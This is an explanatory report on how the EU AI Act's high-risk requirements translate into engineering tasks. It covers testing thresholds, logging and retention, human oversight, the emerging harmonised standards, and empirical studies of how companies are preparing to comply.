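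The risk that remains, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". An engineer can't program that phrase, because somebody has to decide how many creditworthy people the system may turn away and whether it matters if most of them are self-employed.

The rule on testing comes closest to an engineering specification. The provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before it goes on sale. A team can already do this by writing the metrics and thresholds into a file before the test, having the release script reject any model that misses a threshold, and keeping a dated history of the file so that nobody can quietly relax a threshold after seeing the results.

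The team still has to choose the limits and decide how to allow for chance. Suppose the company allows its system to reject at most 5 per cent of creditworthy applicants. It tests the system on 400 people who are known to have repaid their loans, and the system rejects 16 of them, or 4 per cent. That is within the limit, but a system with a true error rate of 5 per cent would do at least this well about one time in five by chance. To keep the chance of such a false pass below 5 per cent, the company can allow no more than 12 rejections among the 400. The word "probabilistic" suggests that the provider should consider chance, but the Act lets the provider choose the metric, the limit and the margin for chance, as long as they suit the system's purpose.

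### Articles 12, 19 and 26: what to log and for how long

Under Article 12, which the European Commission also publishes, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The log has to capture events relevant to three purposes:

- noticing situations in which the system may become dangerous, or in which somebody has changed it so much that the original assessment may no longer hold (a "substantial modification");
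- helping the provider follow the system's performance after sale;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in daily use.

The Act specifies what a log must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. The log must record at least the start and end time of each use, the database against which the system checked people, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. A developer can turn this list almost directly into the columns of a database table.

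The developer of a credit-scoring system has only the three purposes to work from. *Record-keeping*, the online guide for engineers, adds some detail from ordinary machine-learning practice. It recommends recording each prediction and its circumstances, and giving every training run a unique number so that a team can reconstruct how it made a model. The advice is sensible, but a team that follows it cannot be sure that an inspector will find the log sufficient.

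The storage period is more definite. In activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, a copy of the provision on a legal website, the provider must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same minimum for deployers. Who controls the log depends on the installation. If the scoring system runs on the provider's servers, the provider probably holds the log, and if it runs on the bank's own computers, the bank does. (Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires of them.)

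An engineer can program the six-month minimum immediately. The maximum is harder because other laws, particularly data protection law, can override both articles. A log of refused loans contains personal data, so the GDPR's storage limit applies and a lawyer has to set the maximum, as with the deletion job. The team also has to keep enough detail to explain a refusal, but no more than it needs, and account for backups.

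### Article 14: what the overseer must be able to do

A provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Whichever it chooses, under the text published by the European Commission, it must supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it have five abilities. The table gives a possible first version of each for the credit-scoring system.

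| The overseer must be able to | What an engineer could build now | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | A page of measured error rates, and an alert when average scores shift | How much understanding is enough, and how large a shift matters |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A screen that asks for the loan officer's own view before it displays the score | Whether the officer then thinks independently |
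| Interpret the output correctly | A list of the factors that lowered the score | How closely the list must match the model's actual workings |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A button for a different decision, with a field for the reason | How easy an override must be |
| Intervene or stop the system | A control that halts all new scores | What a "safe state" is for this system |

What the stop function in the last row has to do depends on the system. An industrial robot can usually stop moving, but a bank that switches off its scoring system still has loan applications to decide. These could wait, or staff could decide them by hand. Either may be safe, but the engineer has to know which to use before writing the stop function, because the program must send the unfinished applications somewhere.

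The second row is the least like a software requirement, because it concerns the overseer's state of mind, which the engineer can influence but not program. Experiments are needed to test whether such a screen changes anybody's decisions.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, which the provider cannot do. An override button is of little use to a loan officer whose manager questions every override. Many engineers in the privacy studies lacked such authority, so it is encouraging that the Act mentions it at all. But these articles require it only for the person who oversees the finished system, not for the engineer who wants to delay a release.

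The deployer must also follow the instructions for use and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Writing the instructions is therefore part of the engineering work, because the bank will have trouble noticing abnormal scores if the instructions don't describe the normal range.

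Article 14 is again more exact about remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, unless the law exempts a use in areas such as policing or border control. A developer can enforce this by locking the result until two people have approved it from different accounts. The developer could also hide the first person's answer from the second to keep the approvals separate.

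### What a harmonised standard adds

A technical standard is a published specification that companies may choose to follow. In Europe, most come from CEN and CENELEC, two organisations whose members are national standards bodies. A harmonised standard is a standard that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the Commission, the authorities then have to prove that the system does not comply. A company can instead prove compliance in another way, but that takes more legal work and carries more risk.

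The Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Tristan Marcelin, 2026), from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission made the request in May 2023 and that CEN and CENELEC missed both the initial deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, on the quality management system that a provider needs. The others were still in development.

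EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work and does not list the events to log. After a standard is published, the Commission still has to check it against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal. The logging standard is due on 30 May 2027, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. That leaves about six months, including the Commission's review, before the duties begin to apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The Commission's own guidance on monitoring systems after sale, with a voluntary template, is not due until September 2027.

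For general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, the EU took a quicker route. Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission has endorsed. Like a standard, the code gives practical steps for meeting the Act's obligations, but it covers different duties and gives no presumption of compliance. According to Marcelin, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for these models as of October 2026.

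### Logging in the May 2026 draft

The draft European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, is the best example of how a standard can make the Act more exact. CEN circulated it for comment in May 2026, so the details may change.

Article 12 requires that "events" be recorded but doesn't define them. CEN's draft defines an event broadly, as any change of state or circumstances over time, whether a single occurrence or a causal sequence. The examples include a change in sensor input, a fall in prediction accuracy, a change in security status and a decline in data quality.

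The definition also includes an expected change that does not happen. This matters to developers because a program normally records only what it does. Suppose the bank sends fresh repayment data every night and one night the file fails to arrive. The scoring system keeps working with old data, and no error appears. To log the missing file, a developer has to write a separate check that records its absence if it has not arrived by, say, three in the morning.

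The draft repeats the three purposes from Article 12, adds the special rules for biometric systems, and sets separate requirements for events that help to analyse hazardous situations, may indicate a substantial modification, are used for monitoring after sale, or help the deployer monitor operation. A "hazardous situation" is one in which people are exposed to a possible source of harm. "Harm" includes interference with fundamental rights even if the person affected doesn't know about it, as when someone never learns that a faulty score led to a refusal.

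The draft's most useful contribution for engineers may be its clear definition of traceability. The log must let the provider or an authority reconstruct enough to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For example, a lender's team can test this by picking a loan refused last month, giving the log to a colleague who did not build the system, and asking which version of the model produced the score and for what type of loan. If the log contains only the time and the score, the colleague can't answer, and the team knows to add the model version and loan type.

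How much traceability a system needs depends on the harm it could do. The provider compares the hazardous situations it has identified with a table of traceability levels, in which particular characteristics bring extra requirements. For example, if a situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and trace its source.

For some systems, this changes the storage period a great deal. If software that helps doctors find tumours in scans misses one, the patient may not find out for two years, and a log kept for only six months will be gone by then. A bank that refuses a loan by mistake can often still grant it a month later, so a shorter period may do. But an applicant who lost a house because of the refusal would probably call that harm irreversible too. The draft gives the provider better guidance than Article 19 does, but someone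 still has to apply it and choose a number of months.

Tying the log to the risk analysis also means that a hazard nobody thought of may leave no trace in the log, because the provider chooses many of the events to record based on hazards it has already identified. The draft addresses this by requiring providers to keep reassessing which events to log. That helps once complaints or monitoring have revealed a new hazard, but it can't recover events that weren't recorded earlier.

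### How the European draft relates to ISO/IEC 24970

The European draft covers only part of the subject. For the rest it refers to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, and makes some or all of its content part of the European requirements. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a deliberate division of labour in which the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one connects it to the AI Act and maps its clauses to the legal requirements. ISO and CEN have had an agreement since 1991 to avoid duplicating each other's work. In June 2026 the international standard reached its final draft, but neither text was finished.

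The ISO/IEC logging document, whose title begins *Artificial intelligence*, covers common capabilities and requirements for logging and includes a model for organising the information. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by VDE, a German engineering association that sells consulting on the subject, summarises an earlier draft of the document clause by clause. In that draft, the system records information during normal operation, when an automated check runs and when a person intervenes. For an error, the log contains the error code, its severity and the system's response, such as retrying, switching to a fallback or alerting somebody. Other clauses cover who may read, change or delete the log.

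If a developer combined the two drafts, a record for the credit-scoring system might contain the time, the model version, the type of loan, a reference to the applicant's data, the score, and the loan officer's decision if it differed. The developer could build this now with little risk of wasted work, because an inspector would probably want each of these fields whatever the final text requires.

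Even the international draft does not prescribe a fixed log format. Its annex offers a sample data structure that companies can adapt. This makes the standard usable for anything from a hospital scanner to a web service, but two providers could both follow it and produce logs that the same program cannot read. An authority that wanted to check a hundred credit-scoring systems automatically might need a separate converter for each.

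### The drafts on risk management and human oversight

Work on the risk management draft, prEN 18228, started slowly. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the drafters finished it in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope before the public could comment. The version for public comment, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), followed in May.

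The draft standard treats risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, an approach taken from product safety. The provider writes a risk management plan, keeps a file of its decisions, tests the system according to a plan and checks that each measure works. Most importantly, it has to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. The draft makes management responsible for the policy on these criteria, which partly answers who decides, but it expressly does not specify acceptable risk levels. An engineer at the credit-scoring company would at least know whom to ask about the 5 per cent limit and could expect a written answer, but the standard would not show whether 5 per cent was a good limit.

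The lack of specific limits is understandable, because one document has to cover every high-risk use, and a limit that suits loan decisions would not suit a device that monitors a patient's heart. Limits for particular uses would have to come from narrower standards or from regulators. They could also develop through decisions in individual cases, as happened with the fines under Article 25 of the GDPR.

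The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared later still. Its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), dates from August 2026 and was open to public comment in Germany until 7 October. The draft distinguishes three kinds of oversight: reviewing decisions afterwards, stepping in when an alert appears, and watching continuously. The provider also has to consider how quickly a person must react, and what to do when no person could react in time.

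Article 14 lists override and stop functions without mentioning speed. A loan officer has hours to correct a score, so a review at the end of the day may be enough. But a person can't usefully approve each decision of a system that blocks fraudulent card payments within milliseconds, so its designer has to rely on automatic limits and have people review the results later.

The draft also has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, which a developer might otherwise combine in one button. In ordinary usage, a loan officer disregards a score by deciding without it, overrides it by entering a different decision, and reverses it by undoing a refusal the bank has already sent. Reversal is the hardest to build because the program has to find every system that received the refusal, perhaps including a credit agency's database. Other clauses cover tests for automation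 bias, overloaded overseers and the move to a safe state.

The drafts also depend on each other. The logging draft takes its definitions of hazard and harm from the risk management draft, which lists the logging draft among its required documents. The risk management draft cites the logging draft under an older title, from when one document apparently covered logging, transparency and human oversight. A change to one draft can therefore force changes to the others, which probably makes the deadlines harder to meet.

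### How the AI Act compares with Article 25 of the GDPR

| | GDPR, Article 25 | AI Act, high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The controller | The provider for the design, the deployer for the use |
| When somebody checks | No general check before release; authorities mostly investigate afterwards | A conformity assessment before sale, then monitoring in use |
| How exact the duty is | "Appropriate" measures, depending partly on cost; more exact on defaults | Named functions and a few fixed minimums; most limits left open |

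The first difference, probably the most helpful to engineers, is that the AI Act puts the design duties on the company that makes the system (the provider), not on a buyer like the clinic with its appointment software. The provider and its component suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This could reduce the trouble app developers had with third-party code whose behaviour they did not know. But the rule exempts free and open-source tools, except general-purpose models, and open-source code makes up a large part of most software.

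Providers must put a system through a conformity assessment before selling it, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. They must then sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, providers carry out the assessment themselves, so the difference in strictness from the GDPR is smaller than it sounds. According to the amending law, outside assessment bodies currently deal only with biometric systems among those uses. A self-assessment may still make a company look at the finished system, which many companies in the privacy interviews never did, but it could equally just add another document to the file.

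The third comparison is less one-sided. Bygrave called Article 25 of the GDPR a "qualified duty", and cost is one of the qualifications. Article 9 of the AI Act is stricter on paper, because it requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" and that requirement does not mention cost. The Act's six-month minimum, biometric log and two-reviewer rule are also more exact than anything in the first paragraph of Article 25. But the GDPR's rule on defaults is clearer than most of the Act's Article 14, because an inspector can check a default setting much faster than they can check whether a loan officer understands a score.

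### Are detailed standards a good idea?

The privacy studies give a strong reason to want exact rules, since many developers lacked guidelines and even specialists disagreed about what the law required. A small company without a lawyer can still follow a list of log fields. Exact rules also make automatic checks possible, like those behind Google's limits on access to call records. No program can check whether a log is "appropriate". Without common standards, authorities in different countries may also interpret the same article differently, a risk the amending law mentions.

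The most obvious objection to the standards is that they have taken too long. The EU postponed the duties partly because the standards were not ready, so people who apply for jobs or loans will wait 16 months longer for protection. Delays with national authorities also contributed, so the standards bodies are not solely to blame. But the postponement shows a risk in making a law depend on technical documents that somebody else has to write. The official guidance on Article 25 of the GDPR also came late, but companies had a binding duty in the meantime, whereas under the AI Act they have been able to wait.

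A standard has authority partly because many interested groups have examined it and agreed on the text. In October 2025, to make up for lost time, CEN and CENELEC decided to let small groups finish the most delayed drafts and to allow publication after one successful vote, without the usual second one. This saves months but gives critics fewer chances to object. Some groups already had less influence than others. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, participating countries had 12 weeks to vote and comment during the consultation on the quality management standard, while the 17 partner and liaison organisations, including trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies, could only send comments.

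Who writes these standards matters because of the presumption of compliance. The judges Edelman studied only gradually came to treat employers' procedures as compliance, whereas a harmonised standard gives industry-influenced procedures a similar status as soon as the Commission cites it. The comparison isn't exact, because the Commission reviews each standard first and an authority can still prove that a particular system breaks the law. But an authority with few engineers may prefer to pursue companies that haven't followed the standard at all. Access is a smaller problem. DIN sells the draft on human oversight from €105.20, which might matter to a volunteer developer or a small charity, though not to a bank.

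The hardest objection concerns fundamental rights. Engineers can estimate how often a battery will overheat and how badly it will burn someone, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. An acceptable rate of discrimination is much less clear. The credit-scoring company might require that refusal rates for women and men differ by no more than two percentage points, but the system could pass and still treat single mothers badly, because nobody compared them with other applicants. The risk management draft has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but the annex is informative, so a company can meet the standard without following it.

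Having no such limits would not protect single mothers either, since a team with no number to meet may never compare groups at all. A limit seems most useful as a reason to stop a release when the gap between women and men is too large. When the gap is small enough, somebody who knows discrimination law, and preferably somebody who knows the applicants, still has to look at who was refused and why.

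## What happened when the first teams turned the AI Act into engineering tasks?

In the most detailed study so far, developers at a small start-up readily built a log because they wanted one for debugging. They decided that their product already allowed for human oversight, and they saw little point in formal risk management or technical documentation. Interviews and surveys at other companies mostly describe an earlier stage, in which people know the AI Act matters but check compliance by hand, if at all. These interviews and surveys all took place before July 2026, while the high-risk duties were still due to start that August.

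### A workshop at a start-up

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, report action research at a company whose AI software trains industrial workers and supports them on the job. About ten people worked in development and related roles. The company used other firms' AI models and had no high-risk products, but its management wanted to prepare in case stricter duties applied later. Jarvers was both a researcher and the company's AI governance officer.

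The company was already certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certification covers an organisation's policies and procedures, whereas the AI Act sets requirements for each system, such as what it must log. A company can therefore be certified while its developers know little about the Act's requirements for their product.

The researchers went from the legal text to programming tasks in five steps:

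1. Jarvers read the articles that matter most to developers and condensed them into 14 requirements. He left out duties that mainly concern management or outside assessors.
2. He adapted the requirements to the company in two meetings with its chief technology officer.
3. In November 2025 three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner met for a 90-minute workshop. In small groups, they wrote down what the company already did about each requirement, what the product needed and what the team could do next.
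4. The whole team placed the resulting proposals on a chart of impact against effort, and discussed each one until everyone agreed.
5. The researchers refined the proposals, agreed a 12-month plan with the technology officer and entered the tasks in the system that the developers used for all their other work.

Management would pay for a workshop of at most ninety minutes. Jarvers held it during a two-day planning meeting that was already scheduled, which made it easier to get people to come.

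### How the developers ranked the duties

| Requirements | Where the team placed them | Who the team thought would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, human oversight, instructions for use, monitoring after sale | High impact and low effort, or close to it | Mainly users |
| Logging, performance tests, robustness, cybersecurity | High impact, high effort | Mainly developers |
| Technical documentation, data governance, formal risk management | Low impact, high effort (the "Money Pit") | Mainly auditors and regulators |

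Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found three patterns in how the team responded. They call them convergence, existing practice and disconnection.

Logging is their main example of convergence, in which a legal duty matches something the developers already want. When customers reported an error, the developers often had only an incomplete description to work from. Two of them installed Langfuse, an open-source program that records a language model's inputs and outputs, how long each step takes and what it costs. "Now we can trace exactly what happened," one engineer said.

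The installation took about 32 person-hours over two days. The developers wanted it, but after a technical problem on the first day, the technology officer allowed only one more day, because a longer delay might have held up an important delivery to a customer.

The new log records the customer's organisation but not the individual user. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos consider this a gap, because the Act requires some logs to record who verified a result. That rule covers only remote biometric identification, so it would probably not apply to this company even if its products became high-risk. Still, without knowing who did what, an investigator would struggle to find out whether anyone had reviewed a faulty output. The developers did not need names to find bugs, and recording each worker's actions could create a privacy problem.

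Existing practice covers requirements the product already meets, often because of a decision somebody made for other reasons. For example, the Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. In an audit that took about two hours, the company found that its chatbot already did this through its name, an icon and an opening message, so the company only had to document it.

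The team put human oversight in this category too. Users reviewed the AI's output, access controls limited what each person could do, and the software took no action on its own. The developers had chosen this design so that users would feel they were creating with the AI rather than handing the work over to it. The team planned to document the design with screenshots and add warnings about automation bias. It based this classification on the product's features, which cannot show whether users notice the AI's mistakes.

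Disconnection means developers see no link between a duty and a better product. For the technical documentation, Jarvers interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the system's architecture with them, which took about eight hours. The developers thought the diagrams had "negligible" value beyond compliance and worried about having to keep them up to date. They already looked for risks when debugging the software and reviewing each other's code, and they thought a formal, documented risk management process would mainly serve auditors.

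Data governance also ranked low, but this was because the company did not train its own models, so the team could not tell which of the Act's data rules applied to it. The team was also unsure how much documentation to write, because the European Commission had not yet published the simplified form for small companies that the Act calls for. Clearer guidance could solve both problems, but it would not persuade developers that a formal risk process is useful.

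### How far can one start-up's experience be generalised?

After the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that AI governance competes with product improvements for time and resources. Some had also become more positive. One now saw governance less as a "necessary evil", and another had not realised how much the law and the team's own interests had in common.

The complaint is probably more reliable than the praise. The survey asked for participants' names, and the colleague in charge of AI governance read the answers, so participants had a reason to be kind about the workshop but no such reason to tell him that his work got in the way of theirs.

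The researchers took some precautions. An outside facilitator observed the workshop, Papakyriakopoulos had no ties to the company, and the company checked the manuscript only for confidential information. But they studied only one company, which had two ISO certificates and a management that favoured early preparation. They reported on three tasks over eight weeks and chose those tasks to illustrate the three patterns.

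The lack of a high-risk product matters most for the low-ranked duties. The Act does not require a risk management file for this company's current software, so the developers understandably saw little use for one. At a company that sells credit scoring, the risk process would set the error limit a new model must meet before it can go on sale, so developers there might take more interest in it.

### Tracing data through a large company

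At larger companies, nobody knows the whole pipeline, a problem that a team of ten can mostly avoid. In *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) and two colleagues report interviewing 14 people in the EU between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data or machine learning, mostly at large companies in fields such as banking, transport, retail and health. The other four had legal or compliance jobs in the audit industry. The interviews covered data quality under the GDPR and the AI Act, and most participants knew the GDPR much better.

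One data scientist at a bank said reconstructing the full history of a dataset would mean chasing "five different teams and seven different tools". Each team may keep a decent record of its own step, but these records are rarely linked. Common version-tracking tools also record that something changed, but not why. If a team adds a customer's location to a fraud model, the tool records a new version but not the shorter storage limit that came with the location data.

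Deletion is harder in a machine-learning system than in the health app from the programming experiment. Suppose a customer asks a bank to erase their data. The bank deletes the customer's record, but last year's training file still contains a copy, and spending averages that another team calculated from it may still reflect the customer's data. The model was also trained on that data. One engineer asked how to remove someone from all of these, and said that retraining can be too expensive or not feasible.

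Wang and Groth also asked participants how their teams would handle three invented situations. In one, a model already in use performed poorly for a particular group of people. Participants said fixing this could require new data or redesigned inputs and might make the model less accurate overall. One called the result "a negotiation rather than a quality decision", because the business wanted to keep the model running.

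In another situation, a dataset of unclear origin seemed likely to improve results. Several participants would have blocked it until someone established where it came from. One admitted they might try it anyway, "just to see if it helps". The last was an approaching audit. Participants could produce some test results, but many doubted they could document the whole path from data collection to the finished model.

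Much of this work happened only when someone demanded it. One engineer's team diagrammed its data flows only after something had gone wrong. Another participant spent weeks each year on a 200-page report that explained the team's work in plain language. At one company, the data team thought the legal department was reviewing certain procedures, while the legal department thought the data team had them under control.

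*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), another interview study, also found that many companies deal with AI risks only once a problem appears. Wang and Groth did not inspect any systems and recruited participants through professional contacts and AI events, so their study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

### How ready were other companies?

In *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) asked people who turn obligations into requirements for AI projects how prepared their organisations were. They interviewed ten experts, half of them academics, and then surveyed 15 practitioners in early 2026.

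Fourteen of the 15 respondents considered the Act important for their organisation or projects, but only one reported that internal requirements were fully in place and monitored. Seven spent less than ten hours a month on matching legal obligations to their projects and checking them. Six used checklists, tables or wiki pages. Nobody had automated checks that run whenever a developer changes the code, although software teams commonly use such checks to catch bugs. One respondent said the main difficulty was finding capacity for this work under daily pressure to deliver.

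Respondents who worked on high-risk systems seemed less ready than the others, scoring 40 on a readiness index from 0 to 100, compared with 60 for the rest. Only five people were in the high-risk group, so the difference could easily be due to chance. It could also mean that people who have studied the duties closely know better what is missing. Either way, the survey provides no evidence that the companies with the most to do had started earliest. The respondents were volunteers, and many were probably already interested in the Act, so other companies may have been further behind.

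*TechOps* (2025) presents free templates for the documentation the Act requires, and many of the people who tested them had not known about this requirement. Online compliance checkers ask a company questions and tell it which rules apply. According to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), they cover the Act's risk categories better than the duties in Articles 9 to 15, for which a company needs evidence about its data, logs and tests. A start-up could therefore learn from a checker that its product is high-risk and still not know what to build.

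Some established companies already had more of the necessary practices in place. Wagner, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act high-risk requirements readiness*, studied a company that makes network video systems for security and surveillance. They found well-established practices for human oversight, record-keeping, cybersecurity and technical documentation. Data quality was the main difficulty, and people also expected trouble with monitoring products after sale and explaining individual decisions to those affected.

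The result for logging and oversight agrees with the start-up's. The result for documentation seems to contradict it, but the researchers asked different questions in the two studies, and a company can be good at writing documentation that its developers consider useless. The interviewees also had different jobs. According to Wagner and colleagues' poster on the study, they interviewed six people at the company and three outside experts, all in middle or upper management, and the company's legal department did most of its work on the Act. Managers may know that a documentation process exists without having to keep the diagrams up to date.

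Other research is also divided on documentation. *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance* (Lawo, Neifer and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Liebl and Klein in which most practitioners thought record-keeping, human oversight and technical documentation were manageable, and a study by Koh and colleagues in which documentation was a burden. The type of company probably explains part of the difference. Wagner, Song and colleagues (2025) later studied six companies, with 16 interviewees including three independent experts. Their paper, *AI Act high-risk AI compliance challenge and industry impact*, found that the difficulty of compliance depended on company size, experience with AI, existing regulation in the industry, and the values of the industry and the brand.

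### A guideline for agile teams

Schrader, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development*, tried to fit the Act's duties into agile teams' existing routines. They assessed all 113 articles for relevance to development teams and derived 12 short instructions. For example, a team could add a data-quality check to its "definition of done", the list of conditions that work must meet before the team considers it finished.

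Eleven practitioners, mostly managers, coaches and consultants, rated each instruction from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and feasibility, and discussed the ratings in interviews in October and November 2025. Most instructions had a median of 4. The instruction on human oversight was rated highest, with a median of 5 on all three scales.

Two instructions had a median of only 3 for feasibility: documenting how AI had influenced a piece of work, and discussing regulatory changes in retrospectives, the regular meetings in which a team reviews how it works. One participant argued that a single team cannot settle such questions and that the organisation has to coordinate them. Participants generally wanted to share responsibility for compliance rather than leave it to one officer, and preferred extending existing meetings to adding new ones.

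The high rating for human oversight is weak evidence that teams meet Article 14. The instruction is to review AI outputs regularly under human oversight, but Article 14 requires much more of a provider, including override and stop functions. A team that checks code written by an AI assistant could give the instruction full marks without having built either function. Two participants pointed out that developing AI differs from developing with AI, a distinction missing from the guideline. Schrader and colleagues themselves warn that oversight by people without the necessary competence is "ceremonial".

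Another instruction may have lost part of its legal meaning. The Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI systems under an authority's supervision. The guideline tells teams to use "sandbox environments" before releasing a system, and many developers would take that to mean an ordinary test server. Schrader and colleagues acknowledge that no legal experts formally checked their wording, and advise companies to arrange such a check before using the guideline. Short instructions are easier for developers to follow, but don't show them which legal details were left out.

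### Where the results repeat the privacy findings

Teams working on the AI Act had many of the same difficulties as teams working on privacy by design. Vague terms were a problem again, even at the start-up, where Jarvers had simplified the legal language. One participant there said the requirements "could mean everything and nothing". An expert interviewed by Lawo and colleagues could not tell whether human oversight meant watching a system around the clock or reading a report on Mondays. Lack of time, unclear responsibility and late involvement of lawyers also appear in both sets of studies.

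The AI Act differs most clearly from privacy law on logging. It requires developers to record more data, which also helps them fix errors, whereas privacy law often requires them to keep less than they would like. Privacy requirements sometimes matched companies' own interests too, since those that deleted old data usually did so to save storage costs, but privacy law offered developers fewer such benefits.

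The start-up's developers also had more help than most developers in the privacy studies. Jarvers brought them the requirements, explained each one and asked what the team already did, whereas participants in the programming experiment had to approach the expert themselves. This help may explain some of the start-up team's willingness, but the study could not test this because it had no comparison team that received the same 14 requirements by e-mail.

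The experts Lawo and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2024 also recommended that companies reuse the structures and experience they had built up for the GDPR. This should save a large company some work, but it could also carry over old weaknesses. If a company never checked whether its software met the privacy requirements, extending the same procedure to AI will not add that check.

### Does "who benefits?" predict what gets built?

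Participants in the start-up's workshop discussed who benefits from a requirement, and their answers closely match the ranking. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers take a duty seriously if it helps users or their own work, but tend to treat it as box-ticking if it seems to serve only auditors.

That is plausible, but the workshop is a weak test of it. The same people judged who would benefit from each proposal and how much impact it would have, all in one conversation, so the two judgements were bound to agree to some extent. A better test would be to record developers' opinions of each duty, then check a year later which duties the company had implemented and whether the measures worked.

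The question also cannot separate tasks that got done from tasks that did not, because the company carried out all three that the researchers followed. The developers thought the architecture diagrams were nearly worthless, but the company still produced them. The 200-page report described to Wang and Groth also got written. An auditor's demand or a determined governance officer can be enough to get a document written, but the developers' interest may matter more for keeping it accurate.

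Enforcement can also produce changes that few developers want, as it did when Google limited access to call records. Where nobody checks, the developers' own interest probably matters much more.

The start-up's version of the question also covers only users, the developers themselves and auditors, but a high-risk system often affects people outside these groups. For example, the users of a credit-scoring system are the bank's loan officers, who may ask for an override button because it helps them. A test of whether the system treats single mothers unfairly helps people who never see the product and cannot complain to its developers. The test may also reveal a problem that is expensive to fix, and participants in Wang and Groth's interviews said such fixes were hard to justify when the business wanted to keep the model in use.

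Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos suggest explaining to developers how a requirement improves the product. That could help with documentation, which a new colleague might use. It is less likely to work for the fairness test, because the bank may be satisfied with the system as it is. For such duties, someone outside the development team probably has to ask for the result and be able to delay the release until they receive it.

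## How can a team show that human oversight works?

A team can test its reviewers on outputs that contain known errors, then count how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they reject. A review screen, a stop button and a log cannot replace this test, because a reviewer can have all three and still approve everything without reading it. The same is true of the product features that satisfied the start-up in the workshop study. Reviewers can also miss many errors when they do check. In a 2026 experiment, programmers almost always made some extra check of an AI's code, but they fixed only 28 of its 71 hidden defects.

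### Four conditions for effective oversight

Suppose a loan officer reviews each recommendation from a bank's credit-scoring system, using a screen with an override button and a stop button. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that such a person is effective only if they meet four conditions:

1. Causal power: the officer can actually change the outcome.
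2. Epistemic access: the officer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve.
3. Self-control: the officer can decide what to do and then do it, which includes staying attentive.
4. Fitting intentions: the officer wants to reduce the risks.

Any of these can be missing even when all the equipment works. For example, an officer has no causal power if the refusal letter has already gone out by the time the override changes the score on the screen. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options". The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), says it is wrong to assume that operators have the authority to decide and suitable means of overriding the system.

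An officer who sees only a score lacks epistemic access, because the mistake may be in the income figure the system received. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 requires people to be able to interpret the output but does not mention the input. Self-control can fail when the job is too dull for anyone to stay attentive. Intentions can fail when one person has two conflicting roles. For example, a personnel manager may have to prevent unfair rejections but also invite only the candidates who look best on paper.

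People who have to justify their overrides may review more carefully, or they may let an error stand to avoid writing a report. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends asking reviewers for a reason whether they agree or disagree with the system.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the result. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) fits this view. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had a meaningful choice.

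The four conditions are a good way to find out why oversight fails, but a team can't use them to test whether it works. Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much knowledge is "sufficient" for a task, so a bank still has to measure whether its officers catch errors.

### Can an oversight rule make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found that they assumed people could judge when an algorithm was wrong. In most of the studies he reviewed, people were bad at this. They followed bad advice and rejected good advice, and explanations sometimes made them trust wrong outputs more. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

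Green concludes that a duty of human oversight can do harm. The duty reassures the public about a faulty system, so an agency can adopt one that it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to notice.

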